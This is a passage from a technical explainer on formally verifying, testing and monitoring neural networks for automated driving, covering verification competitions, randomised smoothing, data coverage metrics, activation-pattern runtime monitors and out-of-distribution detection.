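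Much of its speed comes from approximation. The MILP method is complete, meaning it always reaches an answer given enough time. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023) explain in *When to Trust AI* that incomplete methods scale better. These methods may return "unknown", but if they are sound, they never classify an unsafe network as safe.

One such method, bound propagation, encloses each undecided ReLU between two straight lines. For example, if a neuron's sum h lies between −1 and 1, its output lies between 0 and (h + 1)/2. A computer can carry these lines from layer to layer with simple arithmetic to get limits on the network's output. If the limits are too loose to settle the question, α,β-CROWN uses branch and bound, as a MILP solver does, but each branch takes little computation, and a graphics processor can work on many branches at once.

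The tool still uses MILP for smaller networks. Larger ones are harder partly because of the constant M in the encoding. Plate, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks*, find that these constants typically grow exponentially with the number of layers if engineers calculate them from simple ranges. Such a calculation ignores the connections between neurons, as the separate ranges in the Audi study did, and later layers can magnify the error. Plate and colleagues also found that redundancy, which developers often want in a network, lengthens solving times.

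These are some of the winner's results from 2026:

| Task | Network | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 300 neurons, 5 inputs | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Photo classification (VGG-16) | 138 million parameters | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Object detection (reduced YOLOv2) | 52×52-pixel images | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Traffic signs | binarised, 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | 0 | 36 | 9 |

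The collision-avoidance networks are the most similar to the highway predictor because their inputs describe the situation directly and engineers can state rules about them. Verifying these networks originally took from seconds to days. In 2026 the three best tools solved all 186 verification problems within a limit of about two minutes per problem. Verifying the 240-neuron highway network took more than three hours in 2017. It might still be slow today because that network has 84 inputs, compared with 5 for the collision-avoidance networks.

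VGG-16 has several thousand times as many weights as any of the highway networks, and is as large as many networks in cars. However, each of the 18 proofs covers only one photograph. It shows that the label stays the same if someone slightly changes one, several or all of its pixels. The object-detection proofs have the same limitation, and the developers had also replaced most of the original network with a much smaller one. The highway proof, by contrast, covered every permitted situation with a vehicle on the left. So verification has grown to networks of a realistic size, but mostly to prove much narrower properties.

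Binarised networks were not easy to verify either. No tool proved any of the 45 claims about the traffic-sign networks, largely because most of them were false. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36, and the other nine remained open.

Certification also requires the verification tools to be trustworthy. In a separate set of 50 questions about adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs, while two other tools reported 17 counterexamples each. These add up to 51, so at least one question must have received both a proof and a counterexample, yet all three tools received full points. The rules accept a counterexample that misses the forbidden outputs by up to 0.0001, because many tools treat the network's arithmetic as exact, while a computer running the network rounds the numbers.

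A larger discrepancy appeared on vision transformers, a newer type of image network. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 claims, while α,β-CROWN proved only 123. No tool found a counterexample, but ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition, so an assessor would have good reason to doubt its extra proofs. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check.

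That would become more useful as AI takes over writing verifiers. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built the runner-up, vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Vibecheck reached 97 percent of the winner's score in the main part and gave no wrong answers there, while the winner gave one.

### Statistical guarantees

Cheng's own research has moved further towards statistics. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety-Critical Systems* (2023), Cheng and several co-authors argued that existing methods don't deliver provable guarantees for such systems. They proposed a two-step verification method that aims at provable statistical guarantees.

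*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025), another paper with Cheng as a co-author, applies a statistical technique to models that take in images and produce text. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to an input many times and takes the most common answer. If that answer has a probability p above one half, and the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, then no change to the input smaller than

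R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can overturn it. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and R is about 0.58.

The calculation requires a fixed set of possible answers, but a language model can phrase the same answer in many ways. Cheng and colleagues therefore sort the outputs into categories, such as harmful and harmless, before counting them.

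The technique uses only the network's outputs, so it works for models far too large for a solver. But the guarantee applies to the majority vote over noisy inputs, not to a single run of the model. Testers also have to estimate p from a sample, so they can state R only with a chosen level of confidence. And R applies only around one input, so it can't establish a rule like the one about the occupied lane.

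## What became of the proposals on understanding neurons and validating data?

By the end of 2018, Cheng and several colleagues had built one tool for examining data and another for examining neurons, but neither does quite what the DATE paper proposed. The data tool measures how varied a data set is and doesn't check it for risky driving. The neuron tool recognises unfamiliar inputs without showing what any neuron means.

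### Measuring how varied the data is

A team that collects road images by driving as far as possible will mostly get similar images. Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, proposed a way to measure what is missing. Experts first list the conditions that matter, such as the weather and the time of day, and the values each can take. Ideally the data would include every combination of values, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of conditions. Their measure, k-projection coverage, requires only that the data include every combination of values for each set of k conditions. With k = 2, the data must include every pair of values from any two conditions.

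Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg (2018), in *nn-dependability-kit*, a paper about an open-source toolkit that includes the measure, give an example with five conditions:

- weather: cloudy, rainy or sunny
- time: day or night
- lane: inner or outer
- road: straight, bending left or bending right
- surface: dry or wet

The five conditions can be combined in 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 72 ways. Taken two at a time, they give 57 pairs of values, including six for weather and time and nine for weather and road. Six photographs from the A9 motorway near Munich cover only 8.3 percent of the combinations but 32 of the 57 pairs (56 percent), because each photograph contains ten pairs. The toolkit recommends a cloudy night on the inner lane of a dry right-hand bend as the next image, which would add seven new pairs. Covering all 57 pairs takes at least nine images, since each image can show only one of the nine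 pairs of weather and road.

The reduction is much larger in realistic cases. Forty conditions with two values each have more than a trillion combinations but only 3,120 pairs. Experts can also exclude impossible pairs, such as sunshine at night, and ask for more examples of important ones. If rain has a weight of 3 and night a weight of 2, the dataset must contain six images of rainy nights. To choose the next image, the program solves an integer optimisation problem, much as the highway verification did. In a small trial with six conditions, Cheng and colleagues started with five images and had to generate six more in a driving simulator to cover every possible pair.

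Checking only pairs of conditions can miss gaps. A data set may include rainy nights, rainy bends and bends at night, but no bend on a rainy night. The check also misses any condition that nobody thought to list, such as low sun.

The measure also can't keep risky driving out of the training data, which was the DATE paper's aim, because recordings of reckless drivers could cover all 57 pairs. The toolkit's two goals for data are correct labels and coverage of all operating scenarios. The aim probably changed because the type of network changed. The highway predictor imitated drivers, whereas the new tools were mostly for networks that find objects in camera images, for which missing conditions are a more obvious danger.

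Cheng's view of testing had also changed. In the coverage paper, Cheng and colleagues call testing the most plausible approach to certification, because formal verification is hard to scale and often lacks a specification. Their measure provides a criterion for deciding when there are enough tests, which the DATE table had removed.

### Recording activation patterns

The coverage paper also suggests why Cheng and colleagues could only partly explain the neurons in their highway network. Engineers can't force a neuron to have a particular meaning, so they can only try to work out its meaning afterwards.

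*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) used neurons for another purpose, to warn when an input is unlike the training data. A network's confidence is a poor indicator of whether an input is unfamiliar. In a later tutorial, *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) ran a network trained to recognize handwritten digits on 10,000 pictures of clothing. The network classified about 4,000 of them as digits with a probability of at least 95 percent.

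After training, engineers build the monitor by running the training images through the network again and recording which neurons in a layer near the output are on (1) or off (0). They keep only the patterns from correctly classified images, in a separate set for each class. They then enlarge each set by adding every pattern that differs from a recorded one in at most γ neurons (a Hamming distance of at most γ).

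Suppose the layer has three neurons and the only recorded pattern for a class is 001. With γ = 1, the set also includes 101, 011 and 000, so the monitor accepts four of the eight possible patterns. With γ = 2, it would accept every pattern except 110 and would rarely warn.

In operation, if the network classifies an image as a car, the monitor looks for the image's pattern in the set for cars. If the pattern isn't there, the monitor warns that the training data doesn't support the decision. The monitor stores the sets as binary decision diagrams, a compact format that makes the check fast but can handle only about 200 neurons in practice, so in larger layers engineers monitor the neurons with the most influence on the class.

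The table shows the results on validation images, which were not used in training. The last column is calculated from the digit network's error rate of 1.19 percent.

| Monitor | γ | Images flagged | Share of flagged images that were misclassified | Share of all errors flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% |
| Digits | 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% |
| Digits | 2 | 0.6% | 31.66% | 16% |
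| Stop sign | 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% | – |
| Stop sign | 1 | 15.0% | 19.44% | – |
| Stop sign | 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% | – |
| Stop sign | 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% | – |

At γ = 2, the digit monitor flags 60 of every 10,000 images, and the network misclassifies 19 of those. A flagged image is therefore about 27 times as likely to be misclassified as an average one. But the network misclassifies 119 of every 10,000 images, so the monitor misses 100 errors. At γ = 0, it catches 82 errors but flags 766 images.

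The traffic-sign results look better, but the team built that monitor for only one of the 43 classes, the stop sign. All the percentages fit a sample of 240 images, in which case 54.54 percent would mean 6 errors among 11 flagged images. The paper also gives no figures for images from outside the two data sets, although the monitor is supposed to detect unfamiliar inputs.

The monitor works without anyone knowing what each neuron means. It can detect a new combination of active neurons, but it can't reveal that a neuron responds to shadows when it should respond to vehicles. If the neuron responded to shadows throughout training, the monitor would not flag it. Neuron-to-feature traceability was meant to expose this kind of problem.

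Cheng and colleagues argue that the monitor would be easier to certify than a statistical detector because its warnings are always genuine. A warning means that no correctly classified training image of that class had a pattern within distance γ. But the network may still be wrong when the monitor gives no warning, as it was in those 100 cases.

In *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng (2020) tested monitors on a network that used camera images to steer on a laboratory race track. The monitors raised too many false alarms, partly because of tiny changes in the light during the day.

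Cheng's solution uses a technique from formal verification to calculate, for each training image, the range of values each monitored neuron could take if small disturbances, up to a limit Δ, changed the image or the values in an earlier layer. The neuron counts as on if the whole range lies above its threshold and off if none of it does. Otherwise the monitor accepts either state. As a result, the monitor provably never warns about an input within Δ of a training image.

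On the track, this reduced false alarms from 0.62 to 0.125 percent, and the monitor detected unfamiliar situations such as darkness, a construction site and ice about as often as before. Even 0.125 percent may be too many for a real car, because at ten images a second it means one false alarm every 80 seconds on average.

Other researchers have also adopted activation patterns. In their tutorial, Cheng and colleagues describe a 2023 detector by a team from universities and industry that outperformed other techniques. It stores the patterns as plain arrays and compares them in parallel on a graphics processor.

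### The metrics and the toolkit

Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks*, assembled a set of measurements for four attributes:

- robustness: how well the network withstands distortion and deliberate manipulation
- interpretability: how well people can understand what it has learned
- completeness: whether the training data covers all important scenarios
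- correctness: whether the network does its task without errors

Pair coverage is one of the metrics for completeness. Another applies the same idea to neurons. For every pair of neurons in a layer, it measures how many of the four on/off combinations the data has produced. A layer of 256 neurons has 2^256 activation patterns but only 130,560 of these pairwise combinations.

To measure interpretability, engineers cover one small part of an image at a time and note where this sharply reduces the network's confidence. The metric is the share of those positions that lie on the object. If five of nine such positions are on a pedestrian, the score is 5/9. In a real street scene, the network recognised a red car mostly from the car itself, but relied heavily on the surroundings to recognise a person in front of the car. Of all the metrics, this one is closest to the DATE paper's row on understandability,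 but it explains one decision by the whole network and doesn't assign meaning to individual neurons. Cheng and colleagues also don't set a minimum score.

The toolkit connects measurements like these to a certification case using Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way of drawing safety arguments. The diagram starts with the goal that the network functions correctly, divides it into goals for data preparation, training, testing and operation, and attaches evidence to each. Pair coverage supports the claim that the data covers all operating scenarios, formal verification supports the claim that the network satisfies written rules, and the runtime monitor provides evidence during operation.

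In one example of verification, a network selects which vehicle an adaptive cruise control should follow. The network has a fixed number of input slots for vehicles and must never select an empty one. Like the highway rule, this rule is easy to state because the inputs aren't pixels.

Cheng and colleagues write that a proprietary version of the toolkit helped improve an Audi component for level-3 highway driving, in which the car drives itself but the driver must be ready to take over. They give no figures for the improvement.

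*Application of the Neural Network Dependability Kit in Real-World Environments* (Sahu, Vállez and colleagues, 2020) describes two later projects in more detail. One network looked for diabetic eye disease in images of the retina, and the other for pedestrians and stationary vehicles in road tunnels. Neither project used pair coverage, because the retinal images had few labels and conditions in a tunnel hardly change. They didn't use formal verification either, partly because the developers didn't understand the networks' features well enough to write rules about them. Poor understanding of neurons therefore also held back the DATE paper's proposal on proofs.

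The toolkit's neuron measurements also suggested that the retinal network was larger than necessary. After the developers removed 74 percent of it, each prediction took less than half the time, with similar accuracy. The runtime monitor found a few unfamiliar images that the network had classified with at least 92 percent confidence. The developers also used activation patterns to find training images similar to a patient's. Doctors could compare the cases for some insight into the network's decision and judge whether to trust it, without anyone having to interpret individual neurons.

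Citations link little of this work to the DATE paper. The toolkit paper cites it as a source for the formal reasoning engine, and the coverage paper cites it as earlier verification work. The metrics paper cites it for interpretability and for the mistaken claim, which it repeats, that MC/DC can require an exponential number of branches. The monitor paper, the 2023 tutorial and the study by Sahu and colleagues don't cite it. The authors and themes overlap, but the coverage paper doesn't present its measure as the data validation that the DATE paper called for, and the monitor paper doesn't mention neuron-to-feature traceability.

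### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

The monitor is one method of out-of-distribution detection, the search for inputs that differ significantly from the training data. According to Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, this matters to a certification case because safety claims hold only under the operating conditions that engineers specified. The system therefore has to recognise when it has left them. Their example is a traffic-sign detector for European cars. Chinese signs are outside its specified conditions, but the network may also fail on a rare European sign, which is within them, because the training data had too few examples.

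Harald Ruess, a co-author of the DATE paper, came to see uncertainty of this kind as the central problem. The DATE paper had tried to extend existing standards. In *Safe AI*, Rueß and Burton (2022) argue that traditional safety engineering doesn't suit AI systems, because it assumes that a human can take over, that the system behaves predictably, and that engineers have a complete specification and well-defined operating conditions. They propose basing the certification case on identifying sources of uncertainty, measuring them and reducing them to a tolerable level. They admit that their outline is sketchy and speculative in places, and the problems they leave open include how to measure the uncertainty adequately.

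Cheng and Ruess then worked together on requirements for detectors. In *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023) argue that the usual performance metrics don't establish safety. They require a detector to accept an input as familiar only if it lies within the specified operating conditions and the network is certain about it. If a car isn't supposed to drive in snow, for example, the detector must reject images of snow.

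The activation-pattern monitor is guaranteed to accept every correctly classified training image. This limits false alarms, but a certification case needs evidence that whatever the monitor accepts is safe. Increasing γ makes safety harder to show, because the monitor then accepts more patterns that never occurred in training.

Since a formal proof would be difficult, Cheng and colleagues suggest statistical tests on data such as a year of recordings from a fleet of cars. They also recommend specifying operating conditions that a detector could recognise. Restricting a car to Munich would probably not meet this requirement, because a detector is unlikely to tell an image of Munich from one of another German city.

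After fortiss, Cheng worked at the car-parts maker DENSO, the research institute Fraunhofer IKS and Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden before becoming a professor in Oldenburg, according to the University of Oldenburg's *Chih-Hong Cheng* page.

Cheng's latest work in this area concerns object detectors that report familiar objects where there are none. A car that mistakes an unfamiliar object for a pedestrian might brake hard for no reason. *Mitigating Hallucinations in YOLO-based Object Detection Models* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem in YOLO, a widely used family of detectors, and identifies faults in the standard test data. Researchers count every detection in the test images as an error because the images are supposed to contain no familiar objects. But about 13 percent of the objects detected in them did belong to familiar classes, such as cars.

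This fault penalises good detectors. If an image contains ten overlooked cars and a detector finds each with a probability of 0.9, the test will on average count nine correct detections as errors. Some of the images that researchers use to set the threshold for familiar objects had a similar fault, because they contained unfamiliar animals such as penguins and camels. Validating the data was worthwhile here, although the faults were unrelated to risky driving.

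He and colleagues also retrained the detectors on images that resemble familiar objects but show something else, teaching them to treat these lookalikes as background. Combined with a filter for unfamiliar objects, this reduced false detections by 88 percent on BDD-100K, a collection of driving images. The method adds misleading but correctly labelled examples to the training data, rather than keeping harmful ones out. An assessor would also want to know whether the retrained detector misses more real pedestrians, since missing a pedestrian is usually more dangerous than a false detection. In a longer version, *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection* (2026), Wu, He and colleagues report that the method also works with two other types of detector, Faster R-CNN and RT-DETR.
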